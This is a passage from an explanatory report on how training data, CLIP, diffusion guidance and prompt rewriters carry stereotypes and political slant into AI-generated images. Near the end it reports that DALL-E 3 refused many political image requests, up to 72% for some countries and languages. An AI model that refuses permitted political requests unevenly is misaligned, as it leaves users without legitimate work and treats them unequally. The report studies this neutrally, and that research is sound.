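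Another problem is that the race classifier's examples of Middle Eastern people were images chosen by keywords in their captions, such as the names of countries. If many of those were news photographs, the classifier may have learned to treat a uniform or a dusty street as a sign that someone is Middle Eastern. It would then label too many people as Middle Eastern in pictures of conflict, whose captions often contain crime words. Checking a few thousand of the crime images by hand would show whether this happened.

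A separate analysis replaced the alt text with a vision-language model's descriptions of each person pictured. The researchers calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a long list of topics and 14 groups, one for each combination of race and gender. The strongest topics for Middle Eastern men included Islam, firearms and the military. For Black men they included basketball, football and assault, and for Black women they included poverty and hunger. For white women they included flowers, weddings and pregnancy.

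This analysis can pick up associations that the alt text leaves out, such as a rifle. But the model that describes the images may add associations of its own, and the topic matching is loose. For example, Southeast Asian people scored highly for the Java programming language, which the researchers attributed to the Indonesian island of Java. "Desserts" also appears among the topics for Middle Eastern men, perhaps through confusion with deserts.

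### Positive and negative captions

Girrbach and colleagues measured the captions' tone with VADER, a dictionary-based sentiment program that scores each caption from −1 to 1. They left out captions that scored exactly zero, so the shares below refer only to captions with some positive or negative wording.

| Group | Share of captions that are negative | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.21 | 0.12 |
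| Men | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Middle Eastern people | 0.40 | 0.03 |

Captions of Middle Eastern people were the most negative of any racial group's, but they were still more often positive than negative. Captions of White and Southeast Asian people had the most positive average scores, at about 0.11. A classifier trained on labelled tweets also showed the difference between captions of men and women.

A word list misses irony and often misses context. It may score "killer heels" as negative, although a shop means it as praise, and do the same to a caption about a charity that feeds war orphans. Such errors probably affect some groups more than others, which would skew comparisons between them, because the groups may appear in different genres. If more of the women come from fashion shops and more of the men from news and sport, part of the gap in tone may come from the difference between sales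 copy and reporting. Comparing men and women within the same websites would separate the effect of genre from that of gender. An image generator trained on the whole corpus would still learn the combined association.

Positive wording is not always respectful. Captions for pictures of women were more positive than those for pictures of men, but the hate classifier also gave them higher scores. Both can be true because a sexual caption can consist of compliments. A measure that only rates captions from negative to positive would score such a caption much like one that praises a woman's research.

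The crime words and VADER's word list are also English, and the 2023 hate audit covered only English captions. More than 3.5 billion of the pairs in LAION-5B have captions that are in other languages or whose language the software couldn't identify. The language labels are also unreliable. Buschek and Thorp found 34 million captions labelled as Luxembourgish, a language with about 300,000 speakers, and most of those they looked at were in English or some other language.

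### Left and right choose different pictures

An editor who captions a picture with only a politician's name still chooses whether to use one where the politician is smiling or scowling. Mosaffa, Rafieian and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Visual Polarization Measurement Using Counterfactual Image Generation*, studied this choice in more than 60,000 pictures of 30 American politicians, published by 20 news outlets between 2011 and 2021.

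Researchers trained a model to guess which outlet had used a picture. They used a second model to make two versions of a politician's portrait that differed only in a smile, then measured how the smile changed the first model's guess. This isolates the effect of the smile better than counting smiles in each outlet's pictures would, because outlets may also cover different events. Reuters served as the neutral baseline.

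Photos of smiling Republicans were associated with Republican-leaning outlets, and photos of smiling Democrats with Democratic-leaning ones. The Daily Mail, Fox News and Newsmax favoured Republicans most, while the Washington Post, USA Today and the New York Times favoured Democrats most. Donald Trump and Barack Obama were among the politicians whose coverage differed most between outlets, while coverage of moderates such as Joe Manchin and Susan Collins differed least. If Reuters itself has a slant, the figures for individual outlets would shift, but the differences between them would not.

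Editors also differ on subjects other than politicians, as Gasparyan and Sirotkina found for migrant caravans. For *Predicting the Politics of an Image Using Webly Supervised Data*, Thomas and Kovashka (2019) collected over a million images on disputed topics such as immigration, terrorism and the environment from left-leaning and right-leaning American sites. Their model correctly identified which side an image came from 71.2% of the time without the article and 80.3% of the time with it.

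Part of that success has nothing to do with slant, because the model relied heavily on logos, and a Fox News logo identifies the source. People found the task hard. When the researchers showed 3,237 of the images to at least three people each, a majority agreed on left or right for only 993. Most pictures in political news may therefore not look partisan on their own, though some clearly do. For example, the researchers print two images on terrorism that their software rated as similar. The one from a left-leaning site shows a white domestic terrorist, and the one from a right-leaning site shows Middle Eastern men.

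*Multi-Modal Framing Analysis of News* (Arora, Yadav et al., 2025) compared the pictures and text in about 500,000 articles from 28 US outlets. The articles came from Common Crawl's news archive; LAION used Common Crawl's general web archive. Language models and vision-language models labelled which aspects of a subject each text and picture emphasised, such as its economics, legality or effect on daily life. In coverage of war, the texts emphasised crime and relations with other countries more, while the pictures more often showed speeches and military equipment. An image generator trained on such pairs could associate a country at war with tanks even if the text was about a treaty.

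The picture labels are the less certain half of this comparison. Two of the researchers labelled 600 images by hand, and their agreement was 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The model's labels can hardly be more reliable than the human labels used to check them.

How these editorial choices affect a generator depends on which outlets are in its training data. The audits of LAION did not count news images by their publisher's politics, so it is unknown whether its pictures of Trump, or of immigrants, come mostly from outlets on one political side. The audits also did not list the words that often appear near terms such as "immigrant", "police" or "trade union" in captions, or ask people with different politics to rate the pictures paired with those terms.

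## How training turns co-occurrence into imagery, and whether it exaggerates it

Caption counts show which associations are available to a model, and training determines which of them it learns. Stable Diffusion relies on two kinds of training, one for CLIP and one for the diffusion model, which extract different statistics from similar data.

### What CLIP learns by matching

In each training step, CLIP receives a batch of images with their captions and has to work out which caption belongs to which image. It scores every combination of an image x and a caption y. The score s(x, y) is the cosine similarity of their embeddings divided by a number called the temperature, which training also adjusts. For an image xᵢ whose real caption is yᵢ, the loss is

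loss = −ln [ exp s(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σₖ exp s(xᵢ, yₖ) ]

where the sum covers all the captions in the batch. The fraction is the probability that CLIP gives to the correct caption, so the loss is small when that caption scores far above the others. CLIP also has to pick the right image for each caption, and the total loss averages the two tasks. Researchers call this objective contrastive, because the score of a real pair matters only in comparison with mismatched pairs.

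The scores that minimise the loss follow from how the batch came about. The real caption comes from the captions that go with image x, so its probability is p(y | x). The other captions are there by chance, so each has its general probability, p(y). The best evidence that y is the real caption is therefore the ratio p(y | x) / p(y), which is how many times more often the caption goes with this image than with images in general. The loss is lowest when exp s(x, y) is proportional to that ratio. The ratio equals p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)), so taking logarithms gives

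s(x, y) = ln [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] + constant

The best score for an image and a caption is their pointwise mutual information (PMI) plus a constant. The constant could vary by image if the model only had to choose captions for images, or by caption if it only had to choose images for captions. Because the model must do both, the constant has to be the same for all pairs. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) restates this result from earlier work. Word2vec's vectors approximate the same quantity for pairs of words.

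Suppose pictures of a street with soldiers are ten times as common under the caption "a street in Baghdad" as under "a street in Lisbon". The best score for such a picture is then ln 10, or about 2.3, higher with the Baghdad caption, although neither caption mentions soldiers.

Real encoders only approximate these scores. Uesaka and colleagues point out that training may not find the best solution, and that a similarity between two lists of numbers can't reproduce every pattern of PMI. A CLIP embedding typically has a few hundred numbers, which have to cover millions of images and captions.

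### Recognising objects in unusual company

The proof is about whole images and whole captions, so it doesn't establish that the PMI of two words affects what CLIP recognises. Qu and Xie (2025) tested this in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*. They counted how often pairs of 21,718 common words appeared together in the captions of LAION-400M, and chose 200,000 pairs in which one word named a class from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They used a language model to write a caption for each pair and the image generator Flux.1-dev to turn each caption into a picture. They then tested whether a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M could identify the ImageNet object in each picture.

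CLIP named the object correctly more often when the two words had a higher PMI (r = 0.97). A correlation this high must describe averages over many pictures, since a single answer is either right or wrong. The size of the effect is clearer from the accuracy itself, which was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of pictures with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. The gap was only slightly smaller in larger CLIP models, falling from 14.8 points in the smallest to 13.4 in the largest.

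Flux.1-dev may have drawn unusual pairs less clearly, which would also lower CLIP's accuracy. Qu and Xie avoided most of this problem in another test by pasting small pictures of other objects onto real ImageNet photographs, so the main object stayed the same. Accuracy again rose with PMI, but the correlation was weaker (r = 0.75), and the gap was 10 points.

The researchers also tested LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures and uses CLIP to encode them. It tended to answer "yes" when a question mentioned things that often occur together, whatever the correct answer was. An audit that uses such a model to label pictures could therefore report an expected object that isn't there, such as a rifle beside a soldier.

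However, CLIP can also recognize unfamiliar combinations of objects. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP models on photographs whose objects had never all occurred together in the training data. The models found the right photograph for a caption about as often as they did with familiar combinations. Their success depended on how often each individual object had occurred in the training data.

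The two studies are compatible if an object is easier to recognise alongside the things it usually appears with, but can still be recognised without them. CLIP could then represent "children flying kites in Mosul" even if no caption combined those words, and Mosul's association with war would matter more for a prompt that didn't describe the scene. But Wiedemer and colleagues tested only tangible objects, so their result may not extend to words like "immigration". Some of their training sets were also small, so two uncommon objects could be missing from the same caption by chance rather than because the combination is unlikely.

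### How a diffusion model acquires default imagery

Diffusion training mixes a clean image x₀ with random noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

The number ᾱₜ is close to 1 when the image has little noise and close to 0 when it is almost all noise. The network receives the noisy image xₜ, the noise level t and the caption c, and predicts the noise ε. Training reduces the average squared difference between the prediction and ε.

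Under a squared error, the network's best prediction is an average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how often they occur with that caption. When the noise is heavy, little of the picture is visible, so the caption has a large influence on the prediction. Later steps start from a partly formed image and fill in details that usually go with both the caption and the shapes already there.

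If the predictions were perfect and the steps small enough, the finished pictures would follow p(x | c), the distribution of training images with that caption. Things often pictured with a word would then become default imagery, which the model draws when a prompt leaves those features open. If 20% of the training images captioned "a street in Baghdad" showed soldiers, so would 20% of the images generated from that caption. Training towards this target reproduces a skew in the data, but nothing in the target would exaggerate it.

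Few prompts match a training caption exactly, so the network also has to generalise from similar captions. For "Toys in Iraq", it may have to combine what it learned from pictures of toys with what it learned from pictures of Iraq.

The diffusion objective depends on how common a feature is, while PMI measures how distinctive it is. Suppose 40% of Baghdad images have a blue sky, the same as images in general, and 20% show soldiers, compared with 1% in general. Blue sky then has a PMI of 0 with Baghdad and soldiers have a PMI of 4.3 bits, but an ideal diffusion model would draw blue sky twice as often as soldiers. Even without exaggerating the association, the model would show soldiers, and so produce a loaded picture, for one Baghdad prompt in five.

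### From counts in the data to skew in the model

Girrbach and colleagues used their gender labels for LAION-400M to test how closely models follow such counts. They took 3,710 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", from two existing lists and analysed those that occurred at least 100 times in the captions. For each word, they took the images that showed only women or only men and calculated the share that showed women.

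They then measured the same skew in the models. For CLIP, they compared a word's average similarity to pictures of women with its average similarity to pictures of men. For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, they aimed for 100 pictures per word, 742,000 in all, using prompts like "A picture of a sailor". They kept only the pictures that showed one person whose gender was clear.

The researchers reported the fit as R², the share of the variation in the models' skew that a straight line based on the data explains. For CLIP, R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on which pictures of women and men they used, and was highest with pictures from LAION itself. It was about 0.64 for both versions of Stable Diffusion. The fit was worse for a list with many adjectives, which often describe things other than people.

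The remaining third or so could have several sources:

- A word can acquire a skew indirectly. "Mechanic" may often occur with "garage", and pictures of garages may mostly show men. Girrbach and colleagues call this second-order transfer and did not test it.
- The relation between data and model may be a curve, which a straight line fits badly.
- These versions of Stable Diffusion encode prompts with OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is private.
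- Stable Diffusion trained on parts of LAION-5B, so the counts from LAION-400M describe its data only approximately.
- The models may exaggerate some associations more than others.

A high R² does not rule out exaggeration. If a model doubled every skew in its data, the points would still lie on a straight line and R² would be 1. A high R² also does not prove that these captions caused the skew, because another collection of web images would probably show mostly male sailors and female receptionists too.

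The test covers gender only. Girrbach and colleagues tried the same test for race and ethnicity, but the results were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred often enough with people who are not white. A political version would need labels for features like weapons, flags and barbed wire, and counts of how often they occur with words such as "immigrant". The same mechanism probably carries political associations into the models, since training treats all features alike, but the effect could be much stronger or weaker than it is for gender.

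### The engineer who seems to lose her job

Amplification means that a model's output is more skewed than the comparable part of its training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured it for gender and occupations with the formula

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. A positive value means that the output is further from an even split than the data.

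In one example, 25% of the training images for "engineer" show women but only 10% of the generated ones do, an amplification of 15 points. However, many of the training captions state the person's gender, and the prompt "A photo of the face of an engineer" does not. Women make up 40% of the training images whose captions state gender and 10% of those whose captions don't. The amplification is zero when the generated images are compared only with the second group, whose captions are more like the prompt.

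The difference comes from markedness, the habit of mentioning a trait only when it is unexpected. Someone captioning a photo of a male mechanic may write "mechanic", but for a woman in the same job they often write "female mechanic". Seshadri and colleagues found that captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. Across occupations, captions were more likely to mention that someone was a woman when women were less common in the images of that occupation.

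The more often captions point out women in male-dominated jobs, the fewer women a model draws when the prompt gives only the job title. In an invented set of 100 mechanics, with 20 women and 80 men, these rates would leave about 6 women and 56 men whose captions don't state gender. A model that learned perfectly would then draw women in about 10% of its pictures for "mechanic", half their share of the data.

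Seshadri and colleagues ran the full comparison on 62 occupations, using four prompts and generating 500 images for each combination of prompt and occupation. For the training data, they began with 500 random captions that named the occupation, then chose captions that were more like the prompts. The table gives the average amplification in percentage points.

| Training captions in the comparison | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
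|---|---|---|
| Random captions that name the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Only those that do not state gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| The 500 most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| The most similar, without those that state gender | 4.35 | 3.59 |

A caption's similarity to the prompt matters partly because a word can have several meanings. Some random captions with "president" referred to the heads of a local business association, an Indian cricket board and an American basketball team's operations. For a prompt with no context, Stable Diffusion mostly drew national leaders, often American ones. The captions most similar to the prompt were also mostly about such leaders, so they made a fairer comparison.

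The remaining 4.35 points may be real amplification or further differences between captions and prompts. The gap also varies by prompt. For version 1.4, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" someone and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of" someone. Wording can even reverse the gender skew, since "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men and "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. A study that tests only one prompt could therefore reach very different results depending on the wording it chooses.

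The researchers also used the training captions themselves as prompts, which removes every difference in wording between prompts and captions. Amplification then fell to 0.68 points. This figure makes the model look better than it is, because more than half of the captions state a gender and the model generated that gender 98% of the time. For captions that don't state a gender, amplification was 2.05 points.

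One can reasonably object to calling the 15-point gap for engineers an illusion, because users who write short prompts do get fewer female engineers than the data contains. But the cause matters to anyone who wants to fix the gap. If the model exaggerated, developers would have to change how it learns or generates images, whereas most of this gap comes from what caption writers mention and leave out.

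Markedness could affect political words in the same way. If caption writers specify "peaceful protest" but use plain "protest" for clashes, the prompt "protest" will produce clashes more often than they appear across all the training images of protests. If writers more often specify "violent protest", it will produce them less often. Counting the adjectives in LAION's captions and labelling the pictures would show which habit is more common.

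### What guidance should do in theory

A faithful copy of p(x | c) often contains pictures that fit the prompt badly, because many web captions do. Most generators therefore use guidance, which pushes each step further towards what distinguishes the prompt from no prompt. During training, developers blank out some of the captions at random, so the network also learns to predict noise without one. At generation, the program combines the two predictions. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write this as

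guided prediction = ε(x, ∅) + w [ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)]

where ∅ stands for an empty prompt and w is the strength. At w = 1 the empty prompt cancels out and only the ordinary prediction for the caption remains. Higher values exaggerate the difference between the two predictions. Users of many programs can set w themselves.

In an idealised version, guidance draws pictures from a distribution proportional to

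p(x) p(c | x)ʷ

Here p(x) is how common a picture is in general, and p(c | x) is how likely that picture is to have the caption c. For a fixed prompt, the formula is equivalent to multiplying p(x) by exp(w × PMI), where PMI is the pointwise mutual information between the picture and the prompt, calculated with natural logs. Guidance therefore favors pictures that are distinctive of the prompt during generation, although plain diffusion training does not reward distinctiveness.

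Suppose a feature appears in 70% of the images for a word and 50% of all images, and nothing else about an image affects how well it fits the word. The odds of the feature are 7 to 3 with the word and 1 to 1 in general, so each unit of strength w multiplies the odds by 7/3. At w = 3 the odds are (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, so the feature appears in 93% of the generated images. The table shows this and three other invented cases.

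| Share of the word's images | Share of all images | Output at w = 1 | Output at w = 2 | Output at w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 70% | 84% | 93% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 70% | 90% | 70% | 38% | 14% |
| 20% | 1% | 20% | 86% | 99% |

Guidance strengthens features that are more common in a word's images than in other images. A feature that 70% of a word's images share therefore becomes rarer if it is even more common elsewhere. The last row uses the figures for soldiers in Baghdad, who appear in a minority of the word's images but are much rarer in other images. If guidance worked exactly like this, soldiers would be in nearly every picture at w = 3, and other occasional associations could become clichés in the same way.

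### Why the measured amplification is smaller

The formula predicts much more amplification than Seshadri and colleagues found. If women made up 10% of engineers without guidance and half of all people pictured, Stable Diffusion 1.5's default guidance strength of 7.5 would leave fewer than one woman in a million engineers, according to the formula. In the example, women made up 10% of the generated engineers.

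Part of the explanation is that combining the two predictions at every step only approximates the distribution that the formula describes. The invented cases also assume that all pictures with a feature fit the word equally well. But some pictures of female engineers fit "engineer" very well because they show a hard hat, a blueprint and a building site. High strength favours the best-fitting pictures, so women need not disappear if some of those pictures show them.

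Seshadri and colleagues' method could also have missed some of the effect. They tested a fixed guidance strength, so their figures combine what the model learned with what guidance added. They excluded occupations that leaned towards one gender in the training images and the other in the output, such as a job that went from 55% women to 30%.

Experiments that vary guidance strength while keeping the model fixed can separate the effects of training from those of guidance. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on small datasets with a known skew. In one dataset, most handwritten digits appeared on a background colour assigned to that digit. In another, nearly all the young faces were female and nearly all the old ones male. The output became more skewed as guidance strength increased, from less skewed than the training data with weak guidance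 and few generation steps to more skewed than the data with strong guidance.

Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied only the number of steps, leaving guidance unchanged. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with more steps. Picture quality stopped improving well before the share of men stopped rising. They suspect that the errors made with few steps push some pictures away from the usual result. The same trained model can therefore seem to amplify or reduce a skew, depending on settings that many audits don't report.

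Kim, Kim and colleagues tested the formula more cleanly in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026). They coloured handwritten digits red or green so that the share of red rose from 20% for one digit to 80% for another. At a guidance strength of w = 1, the shares in the output were about 2 percentage points from those in the training data. In this simple case at least, diffusion training reproduced the distribution almost as well as the theory predicts, and guidance caused most of the amplification. About two thirds of the change came between the two lowest guidance strengths.

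The direction of the shift also broadly matched the theory. Digits whose share of red was below a point close to the overall share became greener, and those above it became redder. In a related method, a separate classifier guides the diffusion model. When Kim and colleagues trained that classifier on data with the colours reversed, the same diffusion model shifted the other way.

They found similar effects in text-to-image models. For 33 occupations, they generated 300 images at each of five strengths and measured how much the share of women varied between strengths. In FLUX.2, the highest and lowest shares differed by an average of 15.9 percentage points. A developer who tested that model at one strength could therefore give quite a misleading account of what users get at another.

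Unexpectedly, in both Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2, increasing guidance tended to reduce the share of women in pictures of an occupation unless they made up more than about 60% at low guidance. The researchers attribute this to the models' tendency to produce women when given no prompt. By their account, an occupation with 55% women has fewer women than is usual for the model, and guidance exaggerates that difference. This resembles the third row of the table, where a majority feature becomes rarer because it is even more common elsewhere.

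To test this explanation, Kim and colleagues shifted the embedding of the empty prompt towards "male". The turning point moved from 61% to 52% in Stable Diffusion 3 and from 63% to 50% in FLUX.2. This is good evidence that the pictures a model associates with an empty prompt help determine the skew of the pictures it makes from other prompts. It is unknown why the two models lean towards women, because their training data is private. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers may have tried to balance the genders. If so, a correction in one place would have made the skew worse in another.

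These experiments may help explain the small amplification that Seshadri and colleagues measured. A model could be less skewed than its data at low guidance strength and match the data at a higher one. An audit at the higher strength would then find little amplification, even though guidance had increased the skew considerably. This is still a guess for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, but repeating the comparison with similar captions at strengths from 1 to 10 would test it. Kim and colleagues varied the strength on version 1.5, but only from 2.5 upwards, which misses the range where their digits changed most.

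An auditor looking for the largest skew across several strengths needs many pictures. By Rahman and colleagues' cautious formula, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 16 points either way with 100 pictures at each of five strengths, and about 5 with 1,000 at each. They also use the same set of starting noises at every strength, so that random variation in the noise doesn't add to the differences between strengths.

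Gender associations may be exaggerated less than others, because women and men both appear in a large share of all pictures. Tanks, refugee camps and burning cars are rare overall but may be common in pictures captioned with certain words, and the theory predicts the largest increase for such features. Researchers could test this easily by prompting an open model for "a street in Baghdad" at several guidance strengths and counting the pictures that contain soldiers. If the share rose steeply with guidance strength, a lower default would remove some of the association, though the pictures would probably fit their prompts less well.

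### When generated pictures become training data

People publish generated pictures on the web, where developers may collect them to train the next model. If each model exaggerated the skew of the last, even a small amplification could add up. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, simulated one round of this process.

The researchers started with CC3M, a set of web images with captions based on alt text, of which about 2.8 million were still available. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate a new image for each caption, then trained versions of CLIP with 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the real images replaced by generated ones. They repeated each experiment three times. They did something similar with COCO, a smaller set with captions by paid annotators, to train models that describe images.

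The results were mixed. As the share of generated images grew, the gap in how well CLIP found the right picture for a caption widened between age groups, narrowed between women and men, and stayed the same between people with lighter and darker skin. Half of the CLIP results had no clear trend. One of the two captioning models wrote captions that revealed more about the skin colour of the people shown, on a measure that rose from 1.1 to 3.1. The other ended at the same score it started with.

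Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the original images were already heavily skewed, so adding generated images with a similar skew changed little. In CC3M's validation set, for example, 3,166 images show people with lighter skin and 318 show people with darker skin. Second, Stable Diffusion 1.5 often blurred faces in groups, which made gender and age harder to see and may have weakened what the new models learned about them. Better generators don't blur faces this way, so any benefit from the blurring would disappear.

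The experiment leaves the main worry about feedback largely unresolved. It used each dataset's existing captions as prompts, which is close to the condition in which Seshadri and colleagues found the least amplification, but people who publish generated pictures often write only a few words and leave the rest to the model. The experiment also covered only one round, on a dataset about 130 times smaller than the one behind the original CLIP. None of the new models generated images. Earlier work by Taori and Hashimoto, which Chen and colleagues cite, found that repeatedly training a model on its own output could increase the biases in a dataset.

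A more realistic test would train several generations of image generators, each partly on pictures that the previous one drew from short prompts. Its designers would also have to choose captions for those pictures. Suppose the prompt "a street in Baghdad" produces a picture with soldiers in it. If the new caption doesn't mention the soldiers, the next model will learn them as part of the street, but if it does, some of the association may move to the word "soldiers".

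## Associations added by the language model that rewrites the prompt

In WORLDVIEW, an audit of prompt revision, Urman and colleagues gave DALL-E 3 the prompt "an opposition politician in Australia". Before the image generator received the prompt, a language model rewrote it to describe a politician in a dark suit in front of the Sydney Opera House, and added a koala on a eucalyptus tree. The koala was therefore part of the generator's prompt, regardless of what the generator had learned from image captions.

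Companies present prompt revision as a way to get better pictures. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation*, a language model such as GPT-5.5 automatically revises prompts "for improved performance". Microsoft's customers can't disable this step for DALL-E 3 on Azure, according to its *prompt transformation* page. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* explains that the rewriter for Imagen 4 is on by default but developers can turn it off. They can see the rewritten text only if the original prompt has fewer than 30 words. xAI stopped returning revised prompts around March 2026, so Urman and colleagues had to leave its system out.

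When a rewriter adds detail to a prompt, it can specify something the user left open. Imagen 4's rewriter turned "a couple" into a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset. DALL-E 3's rewriter turned "a family" into five people of five different ethnicities, perhaps because the developer wanted more diversity.

### How the audit scores a rewritten prompt

Urman and colleagues wrote 280 short English prompts for everyday scenes, such as "a living room", with 20 in each of 14 domains. The domains included housing, work, holidays, politics, immigration, and policing and crime. The team made one version of each prompt without a country and 31 that named a country and were written in a language used there. They sent the resulting 8,960 prompts, in 15 languages, to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026.

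The first score, contextual markedness, measures how much naming a country changes the rewritten text. A program turns both rewritten prompts into embeddings and compares them:

markedness = 1 − cos(e(no country), e(country))

The United States had the lowest average in all three systems, from 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom. Finnish prompts about Finland had the highest, up to 0.47, and averages for countries in the Middle East and North Africa were nearly as high. Translation may have raised the scores of non-English prompts. But Germany had the third-lowest average, below Australia and India, whose prompts were in English, so translation can't explain the whole order.

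A high score isn't a fault in itself, since a living room in Cairo should differ from one in Chicago. The second score, cultural flattening, therefore measures whether the rewriter adds the same few words whatever the subject:

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive of the country. Spread is the share of prompts that received at least one of the country's ten most distinctive words. Both measures exclude the names of countries, cities and landmarks.

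Swiss and Nordic prompts scored highest. Only 15–22% of their added vocabulary was distinctive, but 77–96% of the prompts contained at least one of the top ten words. All three Swiss language versions scored above 0.48 in every system. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages.

Urman and colleagues argue that flattening requires both high prevalence and high spread, but averaging the two lets a high value on one make up for a low value on the other. Switzerland and Finland have high scores because of spread alone. The ranking also doesn't fit very well with the paper's summary, which names non-Western and non-Anglophone countries as the ones that rewriters flatten. Those two rich European countries are near the top, and Romania is near the bottom.

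### Postcards more than battlefields

The added words are easier to interpret than the scores. The language model added snow, pine and birch to prompts mentioning Finland, even those about politics and advertising. It added pyramids for Egypt, deserts and traditional robes for Saudi Arabia, and chalets for Switzerland.

In each of the three systems, none of the ten most distinctive words for Palestine or Ukraine is about war. The words for Palestine included olive groves, keffiyehs and embroidery, and those for Ukraine included sunflowers and embroidered shirts. The slant is very different in LAION-400M, where people labelled as Middle Eastern appear beside crime words three times as often as expected. A rewriter can evidently make a picture more flattering than the captions would, though showing Ukraine through sunflowers and folk costume is also selective.

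The audit can't show whether rewriters add more praise to prompts about some countries than others, because the researchers deleted words such as "breathtaking", "pristine" and "charming" before scoring. They considered these words stylistic padding, though such words are among the most interesting for a study of attitudes. The team has published the rewritten prompts, so someone else could count these words.

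The scores also combine all 14 domains, so they don't show whether rewriting adds more slant to a prompt about immigration or the police than to one about a living room. Separate scores for each domain would be imprecise, because each domain has only 20 prompts per country.

The refusals do vary by domain. DALL-E 3 refused political prompts far more often for some countries than for others:

| Country and language of the prompt | Political requests refused by DALL-E 3 |
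|---|---|
| China, in Chinese | 72% |
| Taiwan, in Chinese | 66% |
| Ukraine, in Ukrainian | 52% |
| Russia, in Russian | 50% |
| English-speaking countries, in English | Under 17% |

Taiwan and Ukraine are democracies, so avoidance of authoritarian governments doesn't fully explain the pattern. The comparison varies both country and language, and sending the same prompts about China in English would separate the two effects. GPT-Image-1.5 refused less often and more evenly. It refused at most 20% of prompts in any domain, and its refusal rates were highest for policing, immigration and politics. Imagen 4 refused no prompts. A refusal returns no rewritten prompt, so the DALL-E 3 results for Chinese politics cover only the requests it accepted.

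### Would the image model have drawn it anyway?

Revision may only spell out what the image model would have drawn anyway, such as a flag in a picture of Britain. Urman and colleagues tested this in the audit's controlled comparison, using prompts about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. They gave the original prompts and GPT-Image's revised versions to SDXL Lightning, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, and to FLUX.2, neither of which has a revision step. A vision-language model then described every picture.

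Markedness rose in the pictures as well, but that is weak evidence of stereotyping. In FLUX.2 the largest rise was for the United States, whose flattening score hardly changed. Longer prompts probably make pictures more distinctive in all sorts of ways. Counts of particular words in the descriptions are more informative:

| Image model | Country | Word in the description | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
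|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | United Kingdom | "Union", mostly from "Union Jack" | 11.7% | 40.1% |
| FLUX.2 | United Kingdom | "Rain" | 0% | 8.8% |
| FLUX.2 | Australia | "Desert" | 0% | 14.3% |
| FLUX.2 | United States | "Suburban" | 1.8% | 12.9% |
| FLUX.2 | India | "Kurta", a long shirt | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| SDXL | United Kingdom | "Union" | 2.2% | 18.2% |
| SDXL | India | "Unpaved" | 6.7% | 0% |

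The objection partly holds for British flags, which FLUX.2 drew in about one in nine pictures from the unrevised prompts, although revision more than tripled that share. The objection doesn't hold for rain and deserts, which FLUX.2 drew only from the revised prompts.

India is a partial exception, because the image models already had strong associations with it. From the plain prompts, FLUX.2 drew bindis, dhotis (wrapped garments) and curry. Revising the prompts added marigolds, the Taj Mahal and rangoli (patterns people make on the ground for festivals). In SDXL, the median rise in markedness for India was only 0.003, which could be due to chance.

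But even here the rewriter replaced some of the image model's associations with others. SDXL's own pictures of India were distinctive for unpaved roads and bare feet. After the rewriter revised the prompts, the unpaved roads disappeared, and marigolds, rickshaws and cricket became distinctive instead. The pictures were still stereotyped, but their connotation changed from poverty to festivity. An audit that measured only how stereotyped they were would have found almost no effect.

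The vision-language model may have missed details or reported some that weren't there. The researchers checked 150 descriptions of pictures from the commercial systems and found no invented cultural details, though they call the check informal.

More seriously, nobody ran the comparison on a commercial image model. GPT-Image might draw more Union Jacks than FLUX.2 from a plain prompt, in which case revision would matter less for GPT-Image. Imagen 4 would have been a good model to test because Google lets developers turn its rewriter off. That test may no longer be possible, because Google discontinued the Imagen service on June 30, 2026, according to cljdoc, a site that hosts software library documentation.

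If a system has no setting to turn off prompt rewriting, an auditor can instead instruct the rewriter to leave the prompt unchanged. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) randomly assigned 2,059 people to DALL-E 2, ordinary DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave the user's words alone. It measured how well people could reproduce a target image, but the same design could measure the slant that rewriting adds. The rewriter might not always follow the instruction, so an audit would have to check the returned prompts.

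Urman and colleagues also extended their test to Switzerland, to separate the effect of revision from that of language. They generated images from the prompts in German, French or Italian, then in English, then in English after revision. Revision introduced words like "lederhosen" and "fondue", while changing the language introduced unrelated words such as "billboard".

### The word "traditional"

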